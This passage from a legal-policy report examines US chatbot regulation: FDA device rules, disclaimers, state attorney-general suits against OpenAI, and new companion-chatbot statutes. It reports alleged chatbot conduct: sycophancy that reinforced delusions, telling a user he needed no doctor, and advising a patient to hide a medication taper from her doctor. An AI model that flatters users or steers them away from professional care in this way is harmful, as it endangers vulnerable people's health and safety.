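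General-purpose chatbots have stayed outside device law mainly because their stated purpose is not medical. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health is meant "to support, not replace, medical care", which keeps diagnosis and treatment out of its stated purpose. But OpenAI also knows how people use its products, and Tech Justice Law cites the company's own figure of more than 230 million people a week asking ChatGPT about health. A regulator could argue that ChatGPT Health has a medical purpose, whatever its launch announcement said, because it was built to interpret test results.

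On November 6, 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. The agency had not authorized any. It asked the outside experts about a hypothetical chatbot for depression, first as a prescription treatment and then as one sold without a prescription. They discussed the evidence such a product would need, what should happen when a user became suicidal, and how to monitor the product after sale. They focused on products that claim to treat an illness and said little about ordinary ChatGPT.

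The FDA has since leaned toward lighter regulation. In December 2025 it announced TEMPO, a pilot program that lets some digital health devices, including ones for behavioral health, reach patients before full authorization while their makers collect data. In January 2026 it relaxed its guidance on wellness products and on software that helps doctors make decisions. Commissioner Marty Makary said that month that software could operate without FDA regulation if it simply provides information. The legal exemption for decision software covers only tools for health professionals, so a company that openly sold a diagnostic chatbot to the public could not rely on it.

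Device law would do little for Winters or the Wans directly, because only the government can enforce it. It also gives developers an incentive to avoid seeking FDA authorization. Woebot, a therapy chatbot with a cautious, largely scripted design, closed its app in June 2025, and its founder largely blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. Its former users could still use ChatGPT, for which OpenAI had never sought authorization.

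### Do disclaimers work?

Every ChatGPT conversation displays a notice that the chatbot can make mistakes. Two decided cases, neither about health, suggest how much legal effect such a warning has.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about discounts for people traveling after a death in the family. The chatbot incorrectly replied that customers could claim one within 90 days of buying the ticket, but linked to a page with the correct policy. Air Canada argued that Moffatt should have read the page and, as the British Columbia tribunal understood it, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called the second argument "a remarkable submission". It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because a customer has no reason to trust one part of a company's website more than another, and awarded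 Moffatt about C$650 plus interest and fees.

In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia judge granted OpenAI summary judgment in a defamation suit brought by Mark Walters, a radio host. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the suit accused Walters of embezzlement. The judge found that no reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have taken the reply as fact. ChatGPT had warned him during the conversation that it couldn't open the document, he knew that it sometimes invented things, and he soon established that the claim was false. The judge also found that Walters had not proved fault and could not recover damages, so OpenAI would have won even without the warnings.

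The two decisions are easy to reconcile because Moffatt believed the chatbot and lost money, while the journalist checked its output and didn't believe it. Neither ruling binds a California court, and the Canadian tribunal handles small claims, but this difference should matter in any case that depends on reliance. A warning works if it arrives when the user needs it and can act on it. The journalist had the real lawsuit to compare with the summary. A man with groin pain can check the answer only by seeing a doctor, and ChatGPT allegedly told Winters he didn't need to see one.

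A chatbot can also undermine its own disclaimer. Winters alleges that in October 2024 ChatGPT told him to consult a healthcare provider, but that it did so less often as their conversations grew longer and its instructions more specific. Researchers led by Sonali Sharma at Stanford found a similar trend across products, with the share of language models' answers to medical questions that carried a disclaimer falling from about 26 percent in 2022 to 1 percent in 2025. In Wan's case, a general notice to check important information would be worth very little if ChatGPT had specifically advised her to hide the taper from the person best able to check it.

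A legislature can strengthen the legal effect of disclaimers. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas ruled that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for drafting wills and contracts, amounted to unlicensed legal practice despite its disclaimers. Within months the state changed its law to protect software with a clear notice that it is no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court threw out the ruling. That rule was sensible for a program that filled in forms, but it would be too lenient for a chatbot that tells a client to fire her lawyer.

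### People with no other help

The best argument against strict licensing rules is that many people who ask a chatbot have nobody else to ask. More than 120 million Americans live in areas with too few mental health professionals. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans get too little help or none with 92 percent of their serious civil legal problems. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in over 18 percent of court filings by people without lawyers. Some of those filings are probably as bad as Dela Torre's allegedly were, but others may have kept someone from losing their home. Users would also lose the small benefits found in the chatbot trials if developers stopped chatbots from discussing depression.

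Whether a ban would help depends on how good the chatbot is compared with what people would do without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 people have a symptom that needs urgent care, and that 60 percent of them would seek it on their own. All of them ask a chatbot instead and follow its advice, and it correctly sends 80 percent to a doctor. If its mistakes are spread evenly, the result is:

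- People who get care only because they asked: 8,000 × 40 percent = 3,200
- People who miss care only because they asked: 2,000 × 60 percent = 1,200
- Net gain: 3,200 − 1,200 = 2,000

A ban would hurt more people than it protected, although courts would hear only from the 1,200. But if the chatbot recognized half of the emergencies, it would help 2,000 people and harm 3,000. That rate is plausible. According to PPC Land, the Turner-Scott complaint cites a test with 60 cases written by clinicians, in which OpenAI's product missed more than half of the high-risk emergencies. The patients were invented, and a newer model may do better. Still, poor access to doctors does not excuse a chatbot that leaves people worse off than if they had relied on their own judgment.

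Lawmakers could also restrict chatbot advice without banning it. California already lets unlicensed practitioners of alternative medicine advise clients if they disclose in writing that they are not licensed. They may not tell a client to stop taking prescribed drugs, or diagnose and treat someone in a way that risks serious harm. A similar rule for chatbots would let them answer most health questions but still cover the worst allegations by Winters and the Wans. Utah is trying closer supervision. In a pilot announced in January 2026, an AI system from the company Doctronic renews certain routine prescriptions after doctors have reviewed its first 250 decisions for each class of drug.

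## What are the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general doing?

Licensing laws cover only a few professions, but consumer protection law applies to almost anything a company sells. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the national version, Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Every state has a similar law, which its attorney general can enforce. By early December 2026, at least 12 states had sued OpenAI, mostly under these laws, and Kentucky had sued Character Technologies. The states' claims are still unproven.

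A state suing a chatbot company only has to show that the company's practice was unfair or its claims were deceptive, while a family suing for wrongful death has to connect the chatbot's replies to one person's death. When Oregon sued OpenAI on November 17, 2026, Attorney General Dan Rayfield said that no specific incident in the state had led to the suit, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). He was reacting to incidents across the country.

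States can also ask for more than compensation. Oregon is seeking at least $2.035 billion and an order requiring stronger safeguards. If Oregon won, that would not decide the Raines' case, but documents that came out during Oregon's case might help them.

### One safety claim, step by step

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI disputes the company's description of ChatGPT as "Built with safety in mind". News From The States reported that the complaint opens with a screenshot of that description from OpenAI's parental controls page.

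Florida courts give great weight to the FTC's interpretation of deception. The FTC considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The company need not have intended to mislead anyone.

A judge would start with what the phrase means to parents, its audience. Read literally, it describes only what the designers were thinking about, and OpenAI could point to its safety staff and tests as support. But the overall impression counts, and a parent might reasonably conclude that ChatGPT is safe for a teenager. OpenAI would probably call the phrase puffery, a vague boast that no sensible customer relies on. That is a fairly good defense for this phrase alone.

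Florida would do better to rely on an OpenAI LinkedIn post, also cited in the complaint, saying that ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default. That implies teens are protected without their parents having to do anything. Florida alleges that the free version of ChatGPT has no age check, and that parents get alerts only if they link their account to their child's, and then only in "limited situations". OpenAI could answer that since January 2026 it has estimated users' ages from their behavior and applied teen protections automatically. The dispute would then be about how often those protections work, which experts can test.

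Materiality would be easy to prove, because the FTC presumes that safety claims matter to buyers. Florida would not need to find a parent who had read the post or show that any child was hurt. To collect civil penalties, it would also have to prove that the violation was willful, which in Florida includes cases where the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive.

Florida law generally allows penalties of up to $10,000 per willful violation, so the total depends on what counts as one violation. Suppose OpenAI published 40 advertisements that misled 40,000 Florida parents. The maximum penalty would be $400,000 if each advertisement counts as a violation, but $400 million if each misled parent does.

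### When is flattery unfair?

Sycophancy is harder to challenge as deception unless the company has promised candid answers, so the states need to argue that it is unfair. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

The states' best argument is that people can't easily avoid being harmed by flattery they don't notice, especially since, as Cheng and colleagues found, they tend to prefer it. Proving substantial injury is harder. The FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness excludes emotional harm in most cases, so a state would need evidence of something more serious than dependence or hurt feelings. It would have to show that sycophancy is likely to cause serious harm to users in general, though not that it caused any one person's death.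 Research on this broader risk is still limited.

Florida overstates some of that research. It cites the four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT to support its claim that teenagers become addicted to chatbots, although all the participants were adults. It also cites a randomized study by Andrew Bean and colleagues. By the state's account, people in the study who used AI reached a wrong diagnosis as often as people who diagnosed themselves. If so, the study is useful evidence that OpenAI oversold ChatGPT as a health adviser, but poor evidence of injury, since the chatbot users did no worse.

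In 2022 the FTC challenged a product's design as unfair, alleging that the maker of *Fortnite* had left live voice and text chat on by default for children and teenagers. The company settled, and the order required it to turn those features off by default. The FTC could seek a similar order over a chatbot's memory or persona. An order to make a model less sycophantic would be much harder to write, because a judge would need a way to measure whether the company had complied.

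### The FTC's inquiry

On September 11, 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and teenagers. The companies were Alphabet (Google's parent), Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The agency asked how they make money from engagement, test for harm before and after release, enforce age limits and use what people tell their chatbots. The companies must respond, but the orders are part of a study and include no accusations of lawbreaking.

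Such studies can take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. In early 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* still described federal enforcement as "looming".

The FTC has taken action over smaller AI products. It accused DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. The company settled for $193,000 and agreed not to claim that it did without evidence. The case is a good model for challenging claims that a chatbot can replace a doctor or therapist, because the FTC did not need to prove that anyone had lost a lawsuit.

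*In re OpenAI* (2024), by the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), asked the FTC to go much further by investigating OpenAI and requiring continued testing. It accused the company of deceiving people directly and of giving other businesses the means to deceive them through its API. The second theory now looks weak at the FTC. In December 2025 the agency canceled its own order against Rytr, an AI writing tool it had accused of helping customers produce fake reviews, partly because it thought the order burdened AI innovation.

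State attorneys general also have stronger financial remedies than the FTC. Many state laws allow civil penalties for a first violation, which the FTC usually can't collect under Section 5. A 2021 Supreme Court decision also made it harder for the FTC to recover consumers' money.

### Letters to the companies

In August 2025, Reuters published parts of Meta's internal rules for its chatbots. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025) says the rules allowed the company's assistants to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" as young as eight. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages. Within two weeks, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and 11 other companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

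The same month, Texas opened an investigation into Character.AI and Meta AI Studio, Meta's tool for creating chatbot characters. Attorney General Ken Paxton suspected both of deceptively presenting their chatbots as mental health tools. That accusation is narrower than the one in the letter and probably easier to prove, because investigators can check whether a character's claimed qualifications are real.

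A second letter, in December 2025, dealt directly with what the attorneys general called "sycophantic and delusional outputs". West Virginia Attorney General's *West Virginia Sends Letter to A.I. Software Companies Demanding Safeguards* puts the number of attorneys general involved at 42. They wanted companies to test for such outputs before releasing a model, let independent reviewers publish their findings, notify users who had received harmful replies, and separate decisions about safety from decisions about revenue. These demands would have addressed some of what went wrong with GPT-4o in April 2025, when OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy.

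A company that received the letter would struggle to claim later that it did not know its chatbot's flattery might be dangerous, although the letter created no new legal duty. West Virginia, which helped lead the group, and Iowa, which joined it, sued OpenAI ten months later.

New York and California have moved more slowly, leading a multistate investigation of OpenAI that became public in June 2026. ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users* reports that New York's subpoena asked for documents about advertising, user engagement, health data, minors and older people, and the company's internal policies for its models. OpenAI said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). An attorney general can obtain such documents before filing a lawsuit, whereas a family normally has to sue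 and wait for discovery.

### Kentucky and Florida

Kentucky became the first state to sue a chatbot company when it filed against Character Technologies in January 2026. The state alleged that the company had misled the public about a product that exposed children to sexual conversations and encouraged self-harm. Bloomberg Government called the complaint a template that other states could adapt to their own consumer protection and privacy laws.

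Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The state accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as trustworthy while knowing it was unreliable and sometimes dangerous. As examples, the state cites Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" and social media posts that encouraged people to use ChatGPT to manage their health care. It also wants to hold Altman personally liable, alleging that he decided which features went into ChatGPT.

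Florida also alleges that OpenAI built ChatGPT to agree with users because longer conversations produce more data and more paid subscriptions, according to the Miami Herald. Florida still has to prove that motive. In its own account of its April 2025 update, OpenAI describes a badly chosen training signal and does not mention subscriptions. Internal documents about how the company measures engagement could show which explanation is closer to the truth.

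Florida has added claims for negligence, product liability and public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole community). These claims lack some of the advantages of consumer protection law, because the state would have to prove that OpenAI's conduct caused harm. Most of its evidence on that point comes from news reports, published studies and other plaintiffs' complaints, so the suit adds little new information about what happened to people like Adam Raine.

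Florida is asking the court for money and for an order that stops OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe and from collecting minors' data without parental consent. The state expressly disclaims any federal claim, which should make it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court.

### Eight suits on one day

On October 14, 2026, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The states share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints. All except Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

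The states accuse OpenAI of falsely calling ChatGPT "trustworthy and reliable". They also say less obvious statements helped create a misleading picture of safety, including the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+, OpenAI's nonprofit status, and a pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research, which they say it broke. The age ratings are probably the strongest of these examples, because parents use them to choose apps, while the computing pledge is unlikely to have influenced many people's choice of chatbot.

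The complaints differ in some respects. Montana's includes claims under its privacy law, and Iowa's has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa also accuses the company of failing to provide proper warnings or restrictions, especially for minors. Like Florida, Iowa cites the families' suits as evidence of harm.

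The states also allege that OpenAI used ChatGPT's sycophancy to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. They want civil penalties, damages and orders changing how ChatGPT works. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some states also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values.

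OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system could be perfect. It pointed to parental controls, break reminders and ChatGPT for Teens, which it had introduced in August. Tests by Mock and colleagues give some support to the claim that OpenAI's protections are better than its competitors', although a chatbot can be safer than its competitors and still less safe than its maker claims.

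Texas sued OpenAI and Altman nine days later, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. California sued in November, mainly over the company's safety claims and the risks of its AI agents.

Oregon's complaint, also from November, alleges that ChatGPT for Teens failed to alert parents when a young user asked about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. If OpenAI promised such alerts, a court could repeat the test to settle whether it kept that promise. But a single question about eating disorders may be for homework, so OpenAI could reasonably have decided not to report every mention of a subject.

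### What Meta's settlement shows

The states hope to repeat their success against Meta. In 2023, 42 attorneys general sued the company over its social media platforms' effects on young people, with claims about addictive design, misleading safety assurances and children's data. Meta settled for $18 billion in August 2026, according to Levy (2026) in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. *Eight States Sue OpenAI* reports that the same legal strategy won a much lower $942 million from Meta. That figure may refer to a separate award.

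The $18 billion payment equals roughly 33 days of Meta's 2025 revenue. It is large enough to make other companies take the states seriously, but Meta can afford it. It also took almost three years to obtain, which is a long time in AI. GPT-4o, the model behind many of the allegations against OpenAI, was already several generations old when the eight states sued.

Like any settlement, it did not decide whether all of the states' legal theories were right. The coalition against OpenAI is also much smaller so far.

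### Is this policy by lawsuit?

Critics of such suits say attorneys general are using vague laws to make rules that legislatures never passed. Nine or more state judges could reach different conclusions about the same chatbot, and OpenAI can't easily run a separate model for each state. The company said it would prefer "pragmatic AI policies that apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". OpenAI has an obvious interest in that position, but a judgment against it wouldn't change other chatbots, some of which may be less safe.

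The states' choice of lawyers adds to the suspicion. Iowa's chief deputy attorney general, Steven Blankinship, asked for approval to hire the private firm Kibler Fowler & Cave on a contingent fee, one that depends on the outcome of the case. He called the arrangement cost-effective and in the public interest. It spares taxpayers the cost of a long case against a rich company. But lawyers paid from the proceeds have a reason to prefer a large payment to a better safeguard, so the attorney general has to keep control of any settlement.

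EPIC replies that no law has an exemption for AI. This seems clearly right for false safety claims. If a car company advertised brakes that it knew were unreliable, nobody would expect a state to wait for a new law about brakes. The First Amendment also does not protect misleading advertising. A judge who orders OpenAI to stop making an untrue claim is not meaningfully setting AI policy.

The criticism is much stronger against the demand to restrict self-improving models. A parent who believed a false claim about ChatGPT does not need that remedy, and a state judge is poorly placed to decide whether a future AI system is aligned with human values. Public nuisance claims raise a similar problem. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because it thought nuisance law was the wrong way to regulate products.

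A company can avoid deception claims by promising less, without making its chatbot any safer. These claims may also discourage companies from disclosing risks, since OpenAI's published estimates of users in crisis now help its opponents prove what it knew. Unfairness claims don't give companies the same incentive to stay silent, but they require better evidence of harm.

The suits may influence legislation even if they fail. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) sees Florida's case as a model for other plaintiffs and a signal to lawmakers about what they might prohibit. Florida's attorney general already wants a statute that goes beyond existing law, with heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors for companies whose chatbots are involved in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*.

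## What do the new American chatbot laws require?

Florida's attorney general is asking for a new chatbot statute, and many other states already have one. Early in 2026, Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. By June, California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington had passed chatbot laws, according to *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). California and New York have since passed second laws that go much further than their first.

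In both states the duties fall on the "operator", the company that makes the chatbot available to users. OpenAI is the operator of ChatGPT, but if a small company builds a companion app on OpenAI's model, that company is the operator. That could be a weakness, because Cantor and colleagues found that models gave riskier answers about suicide through an API than on their makers' own websites.

### Three statutes compared

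New York enacted the first of these laws in May 2025, in a few pages of its budget bill, the New York State Legislature's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025). California followed in October with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). A year later, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a much stricter law for minors, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026).

| | California, SB 243 | New York, 2025 law | New York, 2026 law |
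|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | November 5, 2025 | January 1, 2027 |
| Which chatbots | Those that give adaptive, humanlike replies and can meet a user's social needs | Those designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and sustaining a personal dialogue | Any generative AI that gives ongoing, adaptive replies in ordinary language |
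| Disclosure that it is an AI | When a reasonable person would be misled, and always to known minors | At the start of a conversation (at most once a day) and every three hours | No notice, but the chatbot may not suggest to minors that it is human or alive |
| Suicide and self-harm | A published protocol for preventing harmful content, with crisis referrals | A protocol for detecting and addressing suicidal thoughts, with crisis referrals | No replies to minors that endorse, promote or facilitate either |
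| Other duties to minors | Break reminders every three hours and reasonable measures against sexual content | None | No use of 12 "unsafe" features |
| Reporting | Yearly, from July 1, 2027 | None | None |
| Money | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees | Penalties of up to $15,000 a day | Penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, plus damages and profits |
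| Who may sue | Anyone injured by a violation | The attorney general | The attorney general |

Neither of the older laws requires a company to end a conversation, call the police or tell a parent. California's requirement to publish the suicide protocol may matter more than it seems, because once OpenAI has publicly described how ChatGPT responds to suicidal users, a state can test whether ChatGPT follows that description and accuse the company of deception if it doesn't.

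California's second law, SB 1119, is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Companies will have to limit how long minors can talk to a companion chatbot and alert parents when the chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). They must also assess their models' risks to children and submit to an independent audit (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

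SB 243's extra duties to minors apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor, so a company could avoid them by not finding out. Adam's Law prevents this by requiring operators either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026).

Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225 also take effect on January 1, 2027. Oregon's law lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Washington's is enforced through the state's Consumer Protection Act, which lets people sue over lost money or property but not personal injury. A Washington family could therefore use the law to recover subscription fees, but would need tort law to sue over a death.

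### Which chatbots count as companions?

Whether these laws cover a chatbot depends on what the system can do, or on how the company designed and marketed it. A user's reason for opening it, such as seeking comfort after a marriage ends, does not affect coverage. The table applies the laws' definitions to five products, though no court appears to have interpreted those definitions yet. The last column concerns an exemption that several other states have considered or adopted.

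| | California, SB 243 | New York, 2025 law | New York, 2026 law | Laws that exempt chatbots inside other services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Probably covered | Disputable | Covered | Covered |
| Gemini | Probably covered | Disputable | Covered | Possibly exempt inside Google's other products |
| Claude | Probably covered | Probably not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Character.AI | Covered | Very probably covered | Covered | Covered |
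| Meta's characters | Covered | Very probably covered | Covered | Possibly exempt |

California's SB 243 covers chatbots "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by seeming human and sustaining a relationship over several conversations. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can all do that, whether or not their makers intended it. OpenAI would find this especially hard to deny because it has published an estimate of how many users are emotionally attached to ChatGPT. The law exempts bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance, but people use general-purpose chatbots for much else.

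The word "only" could also cause problems for ordinary businesses. Crowell & Moring describe a hotel's virtual concierge, designed to be so charming that guests keep talking to it. The concierge is exempt if it only answers questions about things like checkout times, but the hotel may be operating a companion chatbot if a guest can return to it every evening to talk about his divorce.

New York's 2025 law is much narrower. It covers only systems that the company designed to simulate a relationship and that do all three things listed in the first table. ChatGPT remembers its users and sustains personal conversations, but it is less clear whether it asks "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions", since a question about the woman's feelings would be a natural response to what she had just written. The law also exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research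 or technical help. That exemption fits Claude best, because Anthropic sells it largely as a tool for work.

The 2026 law avoids these arguments by covering nearly everything. It exempts systems that businesses use internally, but any other customer service bot or research tool is exempt only if it can't discuss anything else. The law protects minors, so the woman would get little from it, but a company could offer her the 12 restricted features only after checking that she is an adult, and not just taking her word that she is over 18. Until then, she would get the version meant for children. Anthropic has required Claude's users to be adults, but that rule alone will not meet New York's requirement.

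### Google and the exemption for built-in chatbots

In September 2026, NPR investigated who was writing these definitions. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported that Google was helping to draft chatbot bills around the country while seeking loopholes, and that technology companies were trying to exempt some of their key products.

Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found that all but one of a group of closely related state bills exempted chatbots built into another service. This could free Google and Meta from duties such as preventing replies that prompt suicidal thoughts. Georgia's SB 540 was the exception, and Whiteboard Advisors described it as putting both companies "squarely in scope". Georgia now has a chatbot law.

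There is a reasonable case for a narrow exemption, since a tool that shortens emails doesn't need to remind anyone to take a break every three hours. But this exemption depends on where a chatbot appears rather than what it does. A teenager who confides in a Meta character inside Instagram faces much the same risks as one who uses a separate companion app. The exemption would also give Google and Meta an advantage over OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI, which mostly offer their chatbots as separate products. New York's 2026 approach is better on this point, because its exemptions depend on a chatbot's purpose and, except for businesses' internal systems, on whether the chatbot can go beyond that purpose.

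In California, OpenAI instead supported Adam's Law, which it said "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools". The company had good reasons to prefer it to alternatives such as AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2025 because he feared it would amount to a ban. A rule that OpenAI can afford to follow may also burden its smaller competitors more.

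### New York's ban on flattery

The 2026 New York law prohibits giving minors a chatbot whose replies "engage in flattery or sycophancy". The attorney general would therefore not have to show that sycophancy was a design defect or an unfair practice. The law also prohibits several features that resemble allegations in the lawsuits, such as encouraging a child to keep secrets, isolate himself or avoid professional help.

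The law doesn't define flattery. A chatbot that calls a 12-year-old clever for solving an equation might violate it, and the maximum penalty is $25,000. A sensible attorney general would not sue over that, but a company has to decide in advance how much praise is too much. The attorney general has the power to issue regulations, and could make the rule workable by adopting a test of whether a chatbot's answers change to match the user's opinion.

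Some of the other bans could backfire. One prohibits a chatbot from using anything personal that a minor told it more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session. This would make it harder for a chatbot to build the dependence that plaintiffs describe. But the law makes no exception for recognizing danger, even when an earlier message would show that a vague new one is serious.

The law also bars the chatbot from asking about a minor's emotions except in direct response to what the minor wrote, whereas a counselor would ask if a child seemed frightened. The new law expressly leaves in place the 2025 law, which requires companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts, so the attorney general will have to reconcile the two. Companies have little time to adapt, since Hochul signed the bill on October 28 and it takes effect on January 1.

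### What would a violation cost?

SB 243 allows damages of $1,000 per violation but does not define a violation. Some breaches are clear, such as operating without a suicide protocol, failing to publish it, or never telling a known minor that he is talking to an AI. A single failure to refer a suicidal user to a crisis line is harder to classify. The law requires the operator to "maintain" a protocol that includes such referrals, so the operator could argue that one mistake doesn't break the law. The user's lawyer would answer that an operator isn't maintaining a protocol if its chatbot doesn't follow it.

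Break reminders show how much the counting matters. Suppose a company knows that a user is 15. For 30 days he talks to its companion chatbot for seven hours without stopping, and the company never reminds him to take a break or tells him that the chatbot is an AI. It should have sent two reminders a day, one after three hours and another after six. A court could count the violations in at least three ways:

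- By duty: 1 disclosure + 1 reminder rule = 2 violations, or $2,000
- By day: 1 disclosure + 30 days = 31 violations, or $31,000
- By missed reminder: 1 disclosure + 60 reminders = 61 violations, or $61,000

For 10,000 users like him, the total would be $20 million under the first method and $610 million under the last. But each user must have suffered an "injury in fact" as a result of the violation. A boy who enjoyed the conversations and slept well afterward may have no claim, even if the company missed many reminders.

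The method of counting hardly matters for the worst injuries. If the boy's treatment and other losses came to $200,000, he could claim that amount instead. The fixed sum mainly helps people with small or uncertain losses, who could not otherwise afford a lawyer.

### Duties, presumptions and the right to sue

Suppose a company posts every notice SB 243 requires and has a suitable suicide protocol. Over several months, its chatbot still persuades a lonely 16-year-old to hide his despair from his parents, and he is badly hurt. Laws differ greatly in how they would treat his case.

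The company may not have violated a law made up of specific duties, as most of SB 243 is. Specific duties are cheap to follow and easy to check, but to write them, legislators have to predict how a chatbot will hurt someone. SB 243 reduces this problem by preserving duties under other laws, so the boy could still sue for negligence.

A general duty of care would require companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, including precautions that legislators hadn't thought of. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) argues for such a duty toward minors, along with safety evaluations and public results. The advocacy group points out that companies can abandon voluntary safeguards whenever these conflict with their business interests. A statutory duty would also spare families disputes like the one over whether OpenAI owed Adam Raine a duty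 of care. However, a company can't be sure what is reasonable until a jury decides, so it may make its chatbot refuse any conversation about distress.

Legislators can give companies more certainty by having courts presume that a company was careful if it met a published standard. The injured boy would then have to prove that the company was careless despite meeting it. Utah's law on mental health chatbots offers a related defense to suppliers that adopt, file and follow a detailed safety policy. Such rules reward companies for testing their products only if the standard is demanding. If the standard required only SB 243's notices, companies could get the legal defense just by displaying them.

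Most chatbot bills rely on the attorney general for enforcement, and a significant minority let users sue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026). An attorney general can ignore trivial violations, but may also miss serious ones for lack of staff. Private suits can address those, although lawyers may prefer violations that are easy to count, such as missed reminders, to difficult injury cases. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model for legislators, lets people sue over breaches of its privacy, data security and disclosure rules. The bills that Transformer examined instead restrict victims' suits.

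Some proposals also prevent companies from avoiding liability through their user agreements. New York's 2026 law voids any contract term that waives liability for violating the law or shifts that liability to someone else in return for access. OpenAI relies on its terms of use in *Raine*, so this kind of rule is valuable to plaintiffs.

The best law would probably combine a general duty of care, a rebuttable presumption in favor of companies that pass independent tests of long conversations, and a right for seriously injured people to sue. None of the three statutes in the first table has all of these.

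### Congress and the effort to override the states

The AI LEAD Act, the product liability bill from Senators Durbin and Hawley, would make AI systems products under federal law, settling the question on which Judges Conway and Kuhl differed. People could sue a developer for designing a product carelessly, giving inadequate warnings, breaking an express promise about the product, or selling it in an unreasonably dangerous condition. Developers could not use contracts to make people give up these rights.

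The GUARD Act, from Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, would require chatbot companies to verify users' ages and prohibit them from offering AI companions to minors. Companies could also face criminal fines if their chatbots solicited sexual conduct from minors or encouraged suicide.

Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote on November 30 that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children or guard against it. Members of Congress keep proposing alternatives. One is the SAFE KIDS Act from Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff, which Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes as a comprehensive federal framework. Another, from Senators Kim and Husted, would prohibit romantic interactions with children and require parental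 safeguards, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

A Senate committee advanced four online safety proposals in August 2026, some of which cover chatbots. According to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, the proposals conflict with a package the House had already passed, which several senators called "toothless". Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that a House Democrat published a draft in October that would make it easier to sue AI developers.

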